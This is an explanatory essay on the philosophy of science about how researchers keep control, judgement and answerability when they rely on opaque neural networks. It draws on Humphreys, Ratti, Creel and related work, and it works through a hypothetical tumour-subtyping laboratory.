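# Human agency in science when researchers use models they cannot fully understand

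## What does it mean to use a model one does not fully understand?

A scientific model represents some part of the world in a form researchers can calculate with, such as a set of equations for a planet's orbit or a computer program that simulates the climate. Before computers, a trained person could in principle follow every step from a model's assumptions to its result. In *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, Humphreys (2009) dates the change to the 1940s, when scientists first automated the path from theory to application in a way that put parts of it out of human reach. Humphreys argues that such methods push people away from the centre of the pursuit of knowledge.

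Neural networks, computer models fitted automatically to data, have widened the gap between what scientists use and what they understand. In 2020 the network AlphaFold2 made it possible for the first time to predict accurately how a chain of amino acids folds into a protein. Experiments have established roughly 300,000 protein structures, and researchers now have predictions for more than 200 million. But as Boge points out in *The Influence of Artificial Intelligence on Scientific Knowledge*, why a protein folds as it does remains an open question. At the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, some 600 million collisions occur every second, and algorithms discard all but about 100. Creel reports in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* that physicists there considered using deep neural networks to make this selection. Some of their colleagues called the change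 "a nightmare" because they wanted to be able to check and understand whatever was discarding their data.

Epistemic agency is a researcher's capacity to direct an inquiry, weigh its evidence, and accept or reject its conclusions for reasons. Researchers may lose some of this capacity when their evidence passes through a model that nobody can fully understand. How much they lose depends partly on what it means not to understand the model.

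### Training a neural network

A neural network is a long formula built from simple units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies the numbers that reach it by weights, adds a constant called a bias and passes the sum on, usually after a small change such as replacing negative values with zero. Boge and Grünke, in *Computer simulations, machine learning and the Laplacean demon*, explain the idea with a textbook network that takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and has to return 1 when exactly one of them is 1. Two units in the middle layer are enough. One formula that does the job is

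y = max(0, x₁ + x₂) − 2 · max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1)

Inputs of 0 and 1 give 1 − 0 = 1, and inputs of 1 and 1 give 2 − 2 = 0. This network has nine weights and biases, and it is easy to see that they make the second term cancel the first when both inputs are 1.

A program, rather than a person, sets the weights of a useful network. It starts from arbitrary values, runs examples through the network and computes a loss, a number that measures how far the outputs are from the desired ones. It then calculates how the loss would change if each weight changed slightly, and moves all the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. The update is θ′ = θ − εg, where θ stands for all the weights and biases together, g for the slope of the loss and ε for the step size. When the loss is low enough, after many thousands of rounds, the researchers freeze the weights and can apply the network to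 new data.

Training produces a list of numbers that together gave a low loss. A pathologist who assigns a tumour to a certain type can give a reason, such as that its cells carry a particular receptor, and a colleague can check this or doubt that it matters. A weight of −0.03 in the fourth layer is not a reason of this kind, because its effect depends on all the other weights. Boge and Grünke estimate that a network of five hidden layers with 300 units each, which physicists tested for use in the search for new particles, contains about a trillion paths between those layers. That network is small compared with some others, which have hundreds of billions of adjustable numbers.

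### A laboratory that sorts tumours

An imaginary laboratory studies one kind of cancer. Pathologists already divide these tumours into four molecular subtypes that differ in which genes are active. The laboratory has samples from 3,000 patients at three hospitals. For each patient, it has the activity of 18,000 genes in the tumour, a tissue slide and a record of whether the cancer came back after standard chemotherapy.

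Its network, which has about 18 million weights, condenses the 18,000 measurements into 32 numbers and then rebuilds the measurements from them. The loss is the error in the rebuilt measurements, so a low loss means the 32 numbers have kept most of what distinguishes one tumour from another. A last step groups tumours with similar sets of 32 numbers. The team trains the network on 2,400 tumours from two of the hospitals and keeps the 600 from the third for testing.

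The tumours fall into five groups. Four correspond to the known subtypes. The fifth is new, and it also appears at the third hospital, where it contains 54 of the 600 tumours. Of those 54 patients, 26 (48%) relapsed within three years, compared with 120 (22%) of the other 546. The laboratory wants to publish the conclusion that a fifth subtype exists and that patients with it are more likely to relapse after standard chemotherapy.

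This conclusion depends on four people. The computer scientist wrote the training program and can explain the loss, the layers and the choice of 32 numbers, but has no view on whether the fifth group makes biological sense. The pathologist can confirm from the slides that four of the groups are the familiar ones, but finds nothing that the tumours in the fifth have in common and does not read code. The statistician can vouch for the comparison of relapse rates, but takes the groups as given. The oncologist who heads the laboratory knows what a fifth subtype would mean for patients and depends on the other three for nearly everything else. None of them can say why a particular tumour falls in the fifth group, and none has seen the code of the commercial program that cleans the raw gene measurements, because its maker keeps it secret.

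### Epistemic opacity

In a 2004 book, Humphreys called the link between the start and the end of a computer simulation epistemically opaque because most of its steps are "not open to direct inspection and verification". Five years later he generalised the idea and defined a stronger form of it. A process is epistemically opaque to a person X at a time t if X does not know, at t, all of its epistemically relevant elements, roughly those that bear on whether the result is justified. It is *essentially* epistemically opaque to X if X's nature makes it impossible for X to know them all. The training program is opaque today to the oncologist, who has never read it, but a few months of study would change that. The model itself is essentially opaque to all four, because no amount of study would let any of them hold its 18 million weights in mind and see how they work together.

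Both definitions are relative to a person, and the weaker one is also relative to a time. San Pedro concludes from this, in *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity*, that opacity comes in degrees. A process can be more opaque to one person than to another, and less opaque to the same person a year later. If the opacity is essential, further learning can reduce it only to a limit set by what the person is able to grasp at all. In the tumour laboratory, the training procedure is nearly transparent to the computer scientist and quite opaque to the pathologist, while the reverse is true of the tissue slides.

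This definition depends heavily on the phrase "epistemically relevant elements", which Beisbart (2021), in *Opacity thought through*, finds unclear. A computation can be divided into steps of different sizes. If the steps are large, such as the state of a simulated climate at a given date, a scientist can know the outcomes of all of them because there are so few, and the simulation hardly counts as opaque. If the steps are as small as single additions, nobody can know them all, but it is doubtful that each one matters. Beisbart therefore proposes that a method is opaque to the degree that people find it difficult to know and understand why its outcomes arise. Boge and Grünke keep the original wording and define a piece of information as relevant if it helps to justify accepting the output or gives insight into how the process leads from input to output.

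The objection is a good one against anyone who measures opacity by counting operations, but it does not remove the laboratory's difficulty. Although the researchers there don't need to know the result of the nine-millionth multiplication, they would very much like to know which genes put a tumour in the fifth group, and on either proposal they lack that information.

### Where opacity comes from

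Researchers can fail to understand a model for several reasons, which call for different remedies. Burrell (2016), in *How the machine thinks*, lists three: deliberate secrecy by companies or states, lack of technical training, and an opacity that comes from the character of machine learning algorithms and the scale at which they run. Disclosure would end the secrecy around the laboratory's commercial cleaning program, and training would help the pathologist with the code. The third problem is harder to remedy, and it has two parts that should be kept separate.

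A model can be hard to understand because of its size. A full simulation for ATLAS, one of the detectors at the Large Hadron Collider, can involve about a million lines of code, and translation into machine instructions may multiply that number by a hundred. No single person will review it all. But physicists wrote each piece for a purpose, based on a model from physics, and they documented much of it. Some 250,000 lines specific to the ATLAS simulations come with about 70,000 lines of comments. Someone who wants to know what a given part is for therefore has a fair chance of finding out, and Boge and Grünke conclude that a group that divides the labour well can make such a simulation transparent to a considerable extent.

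A neural network has no author to consult about its weights, because the training procedure set them. Boge and Grünke trace this further opacity to the method itself. Boge observes that even in a network small enough for people to inspect, it is not clear at first what the individual units contribute or what the network has learned from the data. He cites a study in which the physicists Chang, Cohen and Ostdiek trained a network to distinguish collisions that produce new particles from those that produce known ones. When they removed the information about certain masses from the data, the network failed, which indicates that it had been using those masses. Physicists use the same quantities for the same purpose, so in this case the learned feature already had a name.

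A model may lower its loss by using a weighted mixture of hundreds of measurements that no science has a word for. The fifth group of tumours, for example, could depend on a mixture of 900 genes that no biologist has ever considered together. Even with a complete list of the genes and their weights, the pathologist would still have to ask what the list means.

### Three kinds of transparency, and opacity for everyone

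Creel distinguishes three kinds of transparency in a computation, any of which can be present without the others, so it is useful to specify which part of the computation is opaque.

Functional transparency is knowledge of a program's algorithm, the general rule by which it turns inputs into outputs. Large climate models often lack this transparency. Their builders keep adding components and use kludges, local patches with no theoretical motivation, to make the whole model run, until the program no longer quite carries out the algorithm its designers intended.

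Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code implements the algorithm. Scientists on the Dark Energy Survey, a cosmology project, computed the same model with two standard software packages, CLASS and CAMB, and compared the results. The comparison exposed coding errors that cosmologists had not known about, even though they understood the algorithm.

Run transparency is knowledge of what happened in one run of a program, on a particular machine with particular data. For example, cosmic rays can flip bits in the electronics of telescopes carried by balloon into the upper atmosphere and corrupt the measurements. Even a perfect understanding of the algorithm and the code would not reveal such an error.

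For neural networks the gap is mainly functional. The computer scientist in the tumour laboratory knows the training algorithm and could trace every unit's response to a given tumour, but does not know the rule that the training produced. Run transparency also matters to the laboratory, because Creel's definition covers unnoticed features of the input data. Suppose that all three hospitals sometimes froze samples late, and that late freezing alters the activity of certain genes. The fifth group might then reflect late freezing. The laboratory could not discover this from the network's design or code, but might from the hospitals' storage logs. Creel argues for seeking transparency partly because it helps detect such artefacts, and partly because several leading accounts of scientific explanation require access to the parts of a process and the relations between them. Partial transparency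 of the right kind can be enough for a given task.

Boge and Grünke define a stronger kind of opacity. A process is *fundamentally* opaque if no agent of any nature could ever know everything relevant about it. Their test uses Laplace's demon, an intelligence with enormously enlarged human faculties imagined by the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. Uncontested examples of fundamental opacity are hard to find. Their candidate comes from the Bohmian version of quantum theory, in which an elementary particle has a precise velocity that no conceivable experiment could reveal. Neural networks are not fundamentally opaque, because the demon could recompute every step of the training from the data and the starting weights. The tumour network is therefore essentially opaque to the four people who use it, but it would not be opaque to the demon.

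On this view, a network's opacity always comes from the limits of the person studying it. Alvarado (2021), in *Explaining Epistemic Opacity*, disagrees, arguing that some opacity in simulations and machine learning does not come from people's limitations and would not change if their abilities did. The dispute affects how much researchers can expect better training or tools to help. On either view, the network is opaque to people working now.

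### What a researcher might lose

Complaints about opaque models often conflate four things a researcher could lose. Control over the inquiry is the power to choose the question, data and method. Critical judgement is the ability and willingness to evaluate a result and reject it. Understanding is a grasp of why the result holds. Answerability is being the person others can ask for the reasons behind a claim and expect to provide them.

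Researchers can lose one of these without losing the rest. The laboratory chose its question, samples and test, so it kept a good deal of control, but nobody there understands what unites the fifth group. A tired pathologist who understands the four familiar subtypes might approve whatever group the network returns, which would be a failure of judgement rather than understanding. And the oncologist can sign the paper and agree to take all questions about it without being able to answer the most obvious one.

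Moral philosophy already has terms for the last of the four. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Moral Responsibility*, Shoemaker (2011), in *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability*, builds on an earlier two-way distinction by Gary Watson and argues that we hold people responsible under three separate conceptions of responsibility. Attributability concerns character. An act is attributable to people when it shows what they care about or are committed to, and others may admire or despise them for it. Answerability concerns judgement, and people are answerable when others can reasonably ask them why they did one thing and not another. Accountability concerns regard for others, and accountable people are open to anger or gratitude for how they have treated someone. Talbert (2016), in a review of Shoemaker's later book, *Responsibility from the Margins*,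 stresses that to be answerable in this sense, people must not only have acted on some consideration but also have been able to see the reasons for the alternative.

Smith (2012) rejects this division in *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability: In Defense of a Unified Account* and argues that answerability is the only kind of moral responsibility. On this view, people are responsible for something if they can, in principle, be called on to justify it. That demand makes sense only if the thing reflects their own evaluation of reasons, which is why it makes no sense to ask people to justify their height.

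Shoemaker and Smith write about moral conduct, but the demand for justification extends easily to scientific claims. A referee may ask the laboratory why it reports five subtypes and not four. The computer scientist can reply that the fifth group appeared again in tumours not used to train the network, and the statistician can add the relapse rates. If the referee then asks why one patient's tumour belongs to the fifth group and not the second, the team can show that the tumour's 32 numbers are closer to those of the fifth group, but cannot say what any of those numbers represents.

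## How much control over an inquiry do scientists keep?

The four researchers in the tumour laboratory chose their question, samples and test, but their fifth subtype rests on 32 numbers that a training procedure produced. Philosophers disagree about how much control this leaves the researchers. Humphreys argued that people lose their central place in research when machines form their own representations of the world. Emanuele Ratti, a philosopher at the University of Bristol, thinks this is overstated, because people still decide what a model is for and how to build it.

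### The argument for displacement

Humphreys distinguishes an automated scenario, in which machines carry out all of science, from a hybrid scenario, in which machines do part of it and people have to make sense of the results. In 2009 he expected the hybrid scenario to last for the near future. Scientists in this scenario face what he calls the anthropocentric predicament of having to understand and evaluate methods that exceed their own abilities. Instruments such as radio telescopes took over some of the work of the human senses, and computers later took over much of the work of representing the world and calculating.

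Ratti (2026), in *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science*, reconstructs the rest of the argument from Humphreys's later writings, starting with how neural networks represent their data. Engineers build the hardware and choose the architecture, but training creates the internal representations. In psychiatry, for example, researchers making predictions from brain scans used to extract features that psychiatrists already considered relevant, such as cortical thickness, and give those to the model. Networks can now derive their own features from the raw pixels.

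These features may correspond to real aspects of the world that people are not used to and perhaps cannot interpret. Humphreys therefore asks whether automated science has its own "styles of representation". Ratti prefers the term "epistemic perspective", which also covers questions, methods and assumptions.

People keep control over such a system as long as they can translate what it does into the terms of their own field. In an example Humphreys borrows from the physicist Steven Weinberg, a computer that followed every molecule in a glass of water would produce an enormous amount of tape, and somebody would still have to find the turbulence and the temperature in it. Physicists already have those concepts to look for. They may not have that advantage with a neural network, because it spreads one feature over many units and uses each unit for many features. Humphreys wrote in 2021 that researchers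 often do not know how to work out what such patterns refer to.

When a machine's work can't be translated into terms scientists understand, they can't judge or correct it by their own standards. The machine is then what Humphreys calls a non-human epistemic authority, and people become less central to the inquiry.

Humphreys did not offer this as a case against using the models. He realised about thirty years ago that a network can be inscrutable and still useful, as a post on the academic blog Crooked Timber (2026) points out, and he titled a 2020 chapter "Why automated science should be cautiously welcome". His thesis concerns the place of people in science. Its weakest step is the last one, which concludes that people are no longer at the centre of an inquiry because a model contains untranslatable representations. That follows only if those representations make up most of the inquiry.

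### Tracking and tracing

To test the thesis, Ratti adapts a measure of control from the debate over who is responsible when an autonomous weapon does something wrong. A soldier who watches a screen and presses a button to approve each strike is "in the loop", but may be unable to influence or understand the system. In 2018 the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven therefore set two conditions for *meaningful human control*. The system must respond, in a way people can verify, to the moral reasons that matter in the situation, and at least some of the people who design or use it must understand, both technically and morally, how it reaches its decisions.

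Ratti replaces the moral reasons with the standards of a scientific field. The *tracking* condition holds if a tool or method responds to standards that the relevant scientists accept, and they can establish that it does. The *tracing* condition holds if at least one scientist can explain, in the field's own terms, how the result came about. Scientists have more epistemic control the more fully both conditions hold.

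The polymerase chain reaction (PCR), a routine way of copying a stretch of DNA until there is enough to detect, meets both conditions. Biologists heat the DNA to separate its two strands, short primers attach to them, an enzyme builds new strands, and the biologists then detect the copies. They can check each step against current benchmarks, which satisfies the tracking condition. PCR also meets the tracing condition, because a biologist can explain how a test came out positive by going through the same steps.

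Two kinds of error in neural networks illustrate a loss of control. In the first, called a shortcut, a network that sorts medical images into cancer and non-cancer may rely on non-medical information that the images happen to contain. Its accuracy looks high, but tracking fails because the network doesn't respond to anything an oncologist would count as evidence. In the second, called an adversarial attack, somebody alters a few pixels, perhaps too slightly for people to notice, and the network's performance drops. Scientists find such failures hard to anticipate because they can't trace the computation in terms they understand.

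By this measure, the tumour laboratory has more control over its four familiar groups than over the fifth, which it can't compare with any accepted description. Tracing is weak for all five because nobody can say why the model gives a tumour its particular 32 numbers.

Control in this sense doesn't guarantee a correct result. A method that scientists find easy to track and trace may still violate their standards, but they are more likely to notice if it does.

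### Opacity harms some goals more than others

Ratti's first objection to Humphreys is that opacity matters only for certain goals. It seriously hinders mechanistic explanation, in which biologists show how the parts of a system interact to produce an effect. For instance, a mutation may keep a receptor switched on, so that it signals the cell to divide when it shouldn't. To get such an explanation from a neural network, biologists would have to match the network's components to genes or proteins, and the relations between components to biological relations. In earlier work on cancer genomics, Ratti and Ezequiel López-Rubio argued that this is impossible for the best models. Such models tend to perform better as they take in more features, at least up to a point, but a mechanistic explanation becomes harder to grasp with every part biologists add.

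Another goal of cancer genomics is molecular stratification, the sorting of tumours into classes. Researchers can compare the classes with clinical and laboratory measurements to see whether they are coherent and stable, without having to match the network's components to anything. Ratti concludes that tracking is possible for this purpose and that opacity does not impair epistemic control. He finds the same attitude among the founders of machine learning. In 2001 the statistician Leo Breiman contrasted researchers who want to understand how variables are related with those who simply want a function that predicts well.

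This helps the tumour laboratory, whose work is a case of stratification, but there are two reasons to think Ratti claims too much. First, he makes the argument only for tracking and, for lack of space, leaves out the parallel argument about how networks build their representations. Second, his own definition of control also requires tracing, and comparing the five groups with relapse records doesn't show how the network formed them. The laboratory therefore has less control over its classification than a biologist has over PCR, although it may have enough for its purpose, depending on how thoroughly it has tested the network.

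The other reason concerns new classes. The tumour network is unsupervised, so it had no correct answers to learn from. According to *Automated Discoveries, Understanding, and Semantic Opacity* (2022), a conference abstract, such models can suffer from *semantic opacity*. This occurs when people can translate a model's output into scientific concepts only by using theoretical assumptions about the subject they hoped the model would help them understand. It is especially likely in exploratory research, where little theory guides the work.

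The fifth group has this problem. To call it a subtype, the laboratory must assume something about what makes tumours belong together, such as a common cause or a common response to treatment. The difference in relapse rates is good evidence that group membership helps to predict relapse, but the laboratory could have found the same difference if the network had lumped together two unrelated diseases that both respond badly to chemotherapy. Ratti's argument is therefore stronger for sorting tumours into classes that oncologists already recognise than for discovering a new one.

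### People still choose the data, the metric and the trade-offs

Ratti also objects that Humphreys looks at too small a part of a machine learning system. Before and after training, people define the problem, collect and clean the data, decide how to validate the model, and put it to use. All these steps involve judgements about what makes a system good.

Some of the judgements are about what a vague standard means. Most researchers want representative data, but the tumour laboratory would end up with a different dataset depending on whether it tried to represent age groups, ethnic groups or types of hospital. Most also want a model that uses few resources, which they can measure in time, arithmetic operations or passes through the data. Other judgements settle conflicts between standards. If the laboratory adds patients from a poorly funded hospital to make its sample more representative,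 it may have to accept records full of gaps.

The choice of a performance measure shows how much can depend on such a judgement. Suppose the laboratory wants a cheaper test that recognises the fifth group from the activity of 50 genes, and has trained two networks for it. *Precision* (P) is the share of the tumours a network flags that really belong to the group. *Recall* (R) is the share of the tumours in the group that the network flags. Researchers often combine the two in a single score:

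F_b = (1 + b²)PR / (b²P + R)

The number b sets the weight of recall relative to precision. When b is below 1, precision counts for more, so false alarms lower the score more than missed cases do. The reverse is true when b is above 1. With P = 0.9, R = 0.6 and b = 0.5, for example, the score is 0.675/0.825, or 0.82. The table compares the two networks for 100 patients with fifth-group tumours.

| | Precision | Recall | Patients missed | False alarms | Score, b = 0.5 | Score, b = 1 | Score, b = 2 |
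|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.9 | 0.6 | 40 | 7 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.64 |
| Model B | 0.7 | 0.9 | 10 | 39 | 0.73 | 0.79 | 0.85 |

If doctors plan to give the flagged patients a much harsher chemotherapy, a false alarm does real damage, and the laboratory has reason to set b at 0.5 and choose model A. If they only plan to offer extra scans, missing a patient is the worse error, and with b at 2 the laboratory will choose model B. The two models tie at about b = 0.76. Facts about the networks don't determine what b should be, so the oncologist can choose it, and give reasons for the choice, without understanding the weights in either network.

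Ratti concludes that judgements like this make human agency central again and give scientists at least partial control. The example supports him, but it also shows that scientists can pass up the chance to exercise that control. Researchers very often leave b at 1, which treats precision and recall as equally important. A team that did so here would get model B without having thought about either error.

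In *Why Are Human Epistemic Agents Not Displaced in Machine Learning Scientific Inquiries?*, Styger, de Heer Kloots and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion by looking at neuroscience. To predict how a person's brain responds to a picture, neuroscientists used to rely on features they chose themselves, such as the picture's brightness, colours and contents. They now get more accurate predictions by running the picture through a neural network and using its internal activations as the predictors, although people can't easily interpret these. The same has happened in research on language, where activations from language models predict brain activity better than word length or grammatical category.

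The scientists no longer choose the predictors, which used to express their theories. But they still choose the pictures, how they record brain activity, the network's architecture, its training data, and which of its activations to use. They can also vary these choices and investigate why some lead to better predictions. Styger and colleagues infer that displacement comes in degrees and that the scientist's role has changed rather than shrunk. People spend less time selecting features and more time interpreting models and checking for bias.

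This is good evidence against complete displacement, but Humphreys claimed that people move away from the centre. Scientists can be busy at every stage of a project and still lose something central to it. Styger and colleagues report a similar criticism from Olivia Guest and Andrea Martin. Someone could use a digital clock to predict perfectly what an analogue clock will show, and would learn nothing about how either works. Neuroscientists who want to explain the brain may similarly have lost explanation while gaining accuracy.

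Styger and colleagues accept that people's presence alone isn't enough. They want scientists to reflect on their design choices, which they argue include how far people stay in the loop. Scientists who design their own models do have this choice.

### When a company owns the model

Suppose a company builds its own version of the tumour network from private data and sells online access to it. A researcher at a fourth hospital uploads a patient's gene measurements and receives a number from one to five. She can't see the weights, the training data or the loss. Styger and colleagues describe a similar situation in language research, where many organisations allow only limited access to their largest models through their own interfaces, and most researchers can study only the outputs.

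She still has some control, according to Ratti's argument about goals. Her goal is classification, and she can compare the company's labels with her pathologist's diagnoses and with later relapses. But she doesn't know whether the company trained its model on the public records she uses for the comparison, and if it did, good agreement would be little evidence that the labels are accurate.

The company that supplies a model may also change it between a researcher's test of the model and her study. Riera and Rodríguez de la Vega (2026), writing about ChatGPT-5 in *Ecology at a Crossroads*, argue that generative models are becoming "fluid services rather than static tools", and that this makes replication impossible in principle. Their claim is too strong if the supplier keeps old versions available under fixed names, but whether anyone can repeat the study then depends on a business decision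 that the researcher has no part in.

Ratti's argument about human choices is much weaker in her case. People chose the data, the meaning of "representative" and the value of b, but those people work for the company. Perhaps they set b at 2 because hospitals complain about missed patients. The researcher would have set it at 0.5, because she wants a pure sample of fifth-group tumours to study their biology. If the service reports a probability for each group, she can regain some control by accepting only the tumours with the highest probabilities. If it reports only a label, she has to accept the company's choice and may never learn that the company made one. Styger and colleagues say that researchers who build on other people's models accept those models' design decisions "by proxy", including decisions about values.

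The conditions for control can be met in such a case without helping the researcher. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require only that some of the people involved understand the system, and Ratti requires only that one or more scientists can trace the result. The company's engineers may meet these requirements as well as anyone could. But if their contracts forbid them to discuss the system, neither the researcher nor a referee who reads her paper can benefit from what they know. For a scientific result, it seems reasonable to ask that the people who can trace it also be free to explain it to other scientists.

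A researcher can still choose another model supplier. Styger and colleagues give the examples of BigScience and EleutherAI, two groups committed to open science, which researchers can choose because they share the groups' principles. With an openly released model, the researcher could keep a fixed copy and examine it, although other people would still have chosen its training data.

Comparing answers from several suppliers' models is a weaker check than it appears, at least for large language models, because they tend to make the same mistakes and so will often agree when they are wrong. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (2026) cites an analysis of leading models from four providers, in which the errors of any two models in chemistry and physics had a correlation above 0.8. The analysts attributed this to overlap in the models' training text.

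### How a tool can change what a field studies

The tools scientists choose can influence their aims. Ratti calls this the *normativity* of machine learning, an idea he takes from the philosopher Hans Radder. A technology comes with norms in the sense that it works reliably only if the people around it behave in certain ways. Machine learning in cancer genomics is good at prediction and classification but bad at mechanistic explanation. Biologists who want to get the most out of it therefore have reason to prioritize prediction, even if they have always regarded explaining mechanisms as the goal of their discipline.

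This weakens Ratti's own first objection to Humphreys, that opacity does little damage when the goal is classification. If biologists have taken up classification because their models are opaque, then opacity has reduced their control over their goals, and they meet the standards for tracking partly because the tool determined which standards apply. Ratti concludes that epistemic control in science that depends on machine learning can only ever be partial, though he adds that all scientific methods probably have some influence of this kind. A community loses some agency if its aims change without anyone deciding that they should, but not if it weighs the alternatives and decides that prediction matters more.

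The most extensive evidence of a change in what scientists study comes from *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus*, by Hao, Xu and colleagues (*Nature*, 2026). They examined 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. They used a language model to identify, from titles and abstracts, 310,957 papers that used AI, or 0.75% of the total. The model's classifications scored 0.875 against human experts' judgments, using the formula above with b = 1.

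Individual scientists appear to benefit from using AI. Those who used it published 3.02 times more papers a year and received 4.84 times more citations than those who didn't. Junior researchers who used it became project leaders after an expected 7.33 years, compared with 8.70 for the others. Teams that used AI were also smaller, mainly because they had fewer junior members, with an average of 1.99 compared with 2.89 in other teams.

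For science as a whole the picture is less favourable. To measure how much ground a set of papers covers, Hao and colleagues used a program that turns each title and abstract into a point in a space of 768 dimensions, where papers on similar subjects lie close together. If p₁ to pₙ are the positions of n papers and c is their average, the "knowledge extent" of the set is the distance from c to the farthest paper:

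KE = max ‖pᵢ − c‖

The median extent of the AI papers was 4.63% smaller than that of the others. It was smaller in all six disciplines and in more than 70% of over 200 sub-fields. This measure depends on the most remote paper in each set, but a second measure, of how evenly the papers are spread, also showed more crowding among AI papers. Later papers that cited the same AI paper were 22% less likely to engage with one another. The availability of data seemed to strongly influence where scientists adopted AI, while funding priorities and the earlier impact of a topic had almost no influence. This fits Ratti's account, in which scientists move towards the questions their tools handle well.

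Readers of political scientist Henry Farrell's newsletter, Programmable Mutter, raised several objections. One, who works at Google DeepMind, pointed out that abstracts of AI papers share technical terms such as "neural network", so the program may place them close together even if their subjects are far apart. AI may also suit some areas better than others, in which case AI papers would cover a narrower range of subjects even if AI had not changed what anyone chose to study. Another reader objected to the broad definition of AI, which includes statistical techniques many decades old.

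*When AI Meets Science* (2026), which looks at how papers are distributed over topics, somewhat weakens the objection about vocabulary. In most fields, the five most common topics' share of AI papers was 20 percentage points higher than their share of other papers. Papers that reported methods other than AI were not concentrated in this way.

Other results point towards more variety. *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) found that AI papers were 16.1 percentage points more likely than others to be among the top 10% for novel combinations of existing knowledge. Hao and colleagues themselves found that the papers citing a given AI paper covered 3.46% more ground, on average, than those citing a paper without AI. The reader from DeepMind takes this as a sign that AI research supplies tools that many different scientists can use. He also mentions a DeepMind-funded study that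 used a method better suited to finding causes. It indicated that AlphaFold had helped researchers determine the structures of proteins in less-studied areas. These findings don't necessarily contradict the narrowing, because single papers can combine more distant ideas while the field crowds into fewer topics.

All the large comparisons of AI papers with other papers are correlational, and Hao and colleagues say they can't fully establish cause and effect. They found that the individual advantages persisted among scientists with similar early careers. But two scientists with similar records may still differ in funding, colleagues or ambition, any of which could lead one both to adopt AI and to publish more. The data also don't show what the same people would have studied without AI.

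Drawing conclusions about agency from these numbers is even harder. A field may concentrate on fewer topics because its members have deliberately agreed on what is important, and we can't distinguish this from unthinking drift using publication records. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of opacity. Principal component analysis, a standard way of condensing many variables into a few, is among the AI methods that Hao and colleagues found most often, and statisticians can follow it step by step. Scientists may move toward subjects with plenty of data whether or not they understand their tools.

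The effects of earlier AI may also be a poor guide to those of current models. Most of the period that Hao and colleagues studied came before large language models, and their data end in March 2025. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes theoretical work by the economist Joshua Gans in which the effect of AI depends on how capable it is. In this theory, weak or moderate AI makes it easier to fill gaps in familiar areas, so scientists stay there, but they do more novel research once AI is capable enough.

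### Private tools and concentrated computing power

Whoever owns a tool can also limit which questions scientists can ask with it. Ivan Jarić and colleagues examine this in *The black-box future of ecology and conservation* (*BioScience*, August 2026). They use "black box" for any system that people rely on but can't independently inspect, evaluate, reproduce or even understand, according to ThePrint's *AI is helping biodiversity research. Scientists can't see behind the algorithms* (2026).

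Jarić and his co-authors give many examples that don't involve neural networks. A University of Exeter press release, *Scientists increasingly depend on 'black-box' tools they cannot control or fully understand*, mentions wildlife trackers that give researchers an animal's processed locations but not the raw data. An ecologist who suspects that the processing has smoothed away short, sudden movements cannot check. Ecologists also use satellite products with proprietary processing, and data from social media platforms whose hidden algorithms and changing policies may bias the results. Jarić says that private companies often restrict information about their systems for commercial reasons. His co-author Karen Anderson adds that some tools have become so complex that even their developers struggle to understand them.

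Jarić and colleagues recommend open-source software and hardware wherever possible. Where scientists must use a proprietary tool, they should test it on transparent datasets, compare it with other methods and record its version and settings. The researcher at the fourth hospital could do all of this, which would let her detect some of the company's errors and changes, but she still couldn't alter the choices that went into the model. Jarić and colleagues concede that these remedies may not work for some black boxes, and they see pressure to publish as one reason scientists adopt such tools anyway.

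Few scientists can escape the problem by building their own large models. Mussgnug, Leonelli and Vallor observe in *Responsible AI for Research* that often only the most powerful companies and a handful of prestigious institutions have the necessary computing power. Access is even more unequal between countries. Some have public computing facilities where researchers can develop advanced AI, others have facilities suited mostly to running existing models, and many have neither.

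The main example is the use of AI to estimate poverty in the Global South from satellite images and mobile phone records. Institutions in richer countries typically hold the data and host the models, so local governments and communities have little say in their use. The benefits to the people concerned are uncertain, since aid programmes have rarely used these predictions and, where they did, targeting aid this way was not much better than targeting broad categories of people. Meanwhile, the researchers gain skills they can take to industry.

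Mussgnug and colleagues think that this concentration is bad for knowledge as well as unfair. When a few organisations' models become standard in a field, their users inherit the assumptions built into them. Fewer people are then able to notice a wrong assumption, and science depends on criticism from people with different points of view. This argument is based on the philosophy of science rather than on measurement, and it is strongest for models that no outsider can retrain or modify. Mussgnug and colleagues also acknowledge that the Chinese company DeepSeek has cast doubt on the supposed link between computing power and performance. If good models become cheaper to train, more laboratories will be able to choose their own data and their own value of b, though ecologists will still need the makers of wildlife trackers to release the raw data.

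## When is it reasonable to rely on an opaque model's output?

Researchers can measure how often a model is right even if they cannot understand how it works or its supplier will not let them examine it. Some philosophers think this evidence can justify believing the model's next output. Others reply that past success is a poor guide to the next case unless somebody knows what that success depended on.

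### Computational reliabilism

The best-known defence of relying on opaque computations is Durán and Formanek's *Grounds for Trust* (2018), which is mainly about simulations. It builds on Alvin Goldman's theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. In Goldman's example, one good cup of espresso might be luck, but if the machine is reliable, the next cup will probably be good too, and customers can expect this without taking the machine apart. Durán and Formanek's *computational reliabilism* applies this theory to computers, so a scientist who believes a result because a reliable computation produced it is justified, even if nobody could check every step.

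On Goldman's theory, the process only has to be reliable, and the believer needs no evidence that it is. Durán and Formanek think that in science, researchers must also have reasons for calling a procedure reliable. Those reasons may depend on further computations. For example, a simulation of how neighbourhoods become segregated may start by placing households at random, so the reliability of its results depends on the program that generates the random numbers. Durán and Formanek admit they cannot say where this chain of checks ends.

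They use the word "trust" but defend reliance, which means counting on something to work. Many philosophers reserve "trust" for agents whom others can hold responsible. Whether science can do without someone to hold responsible is a separate question.

Durán and Formanek name four grounds for calling a computation reliable, of which verification and validation are the strongest. Verification checks whether a program correctly solves the mathematical model behind it, and validation checks whether the results match measurements of the real system. The tumour laboratory can verify its training program by running it on artificial data where the computer scientist has planted groups. It can validate the four familiar groups against the pathologist's diagnoses, but it has no diagnoses for the fifth. Verification also covers less for a network than for a simulation. Programmers can compare a climate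 program with the equations it is supposed to solve, but nobody wrote down in advance what rule the tumour network should learn.

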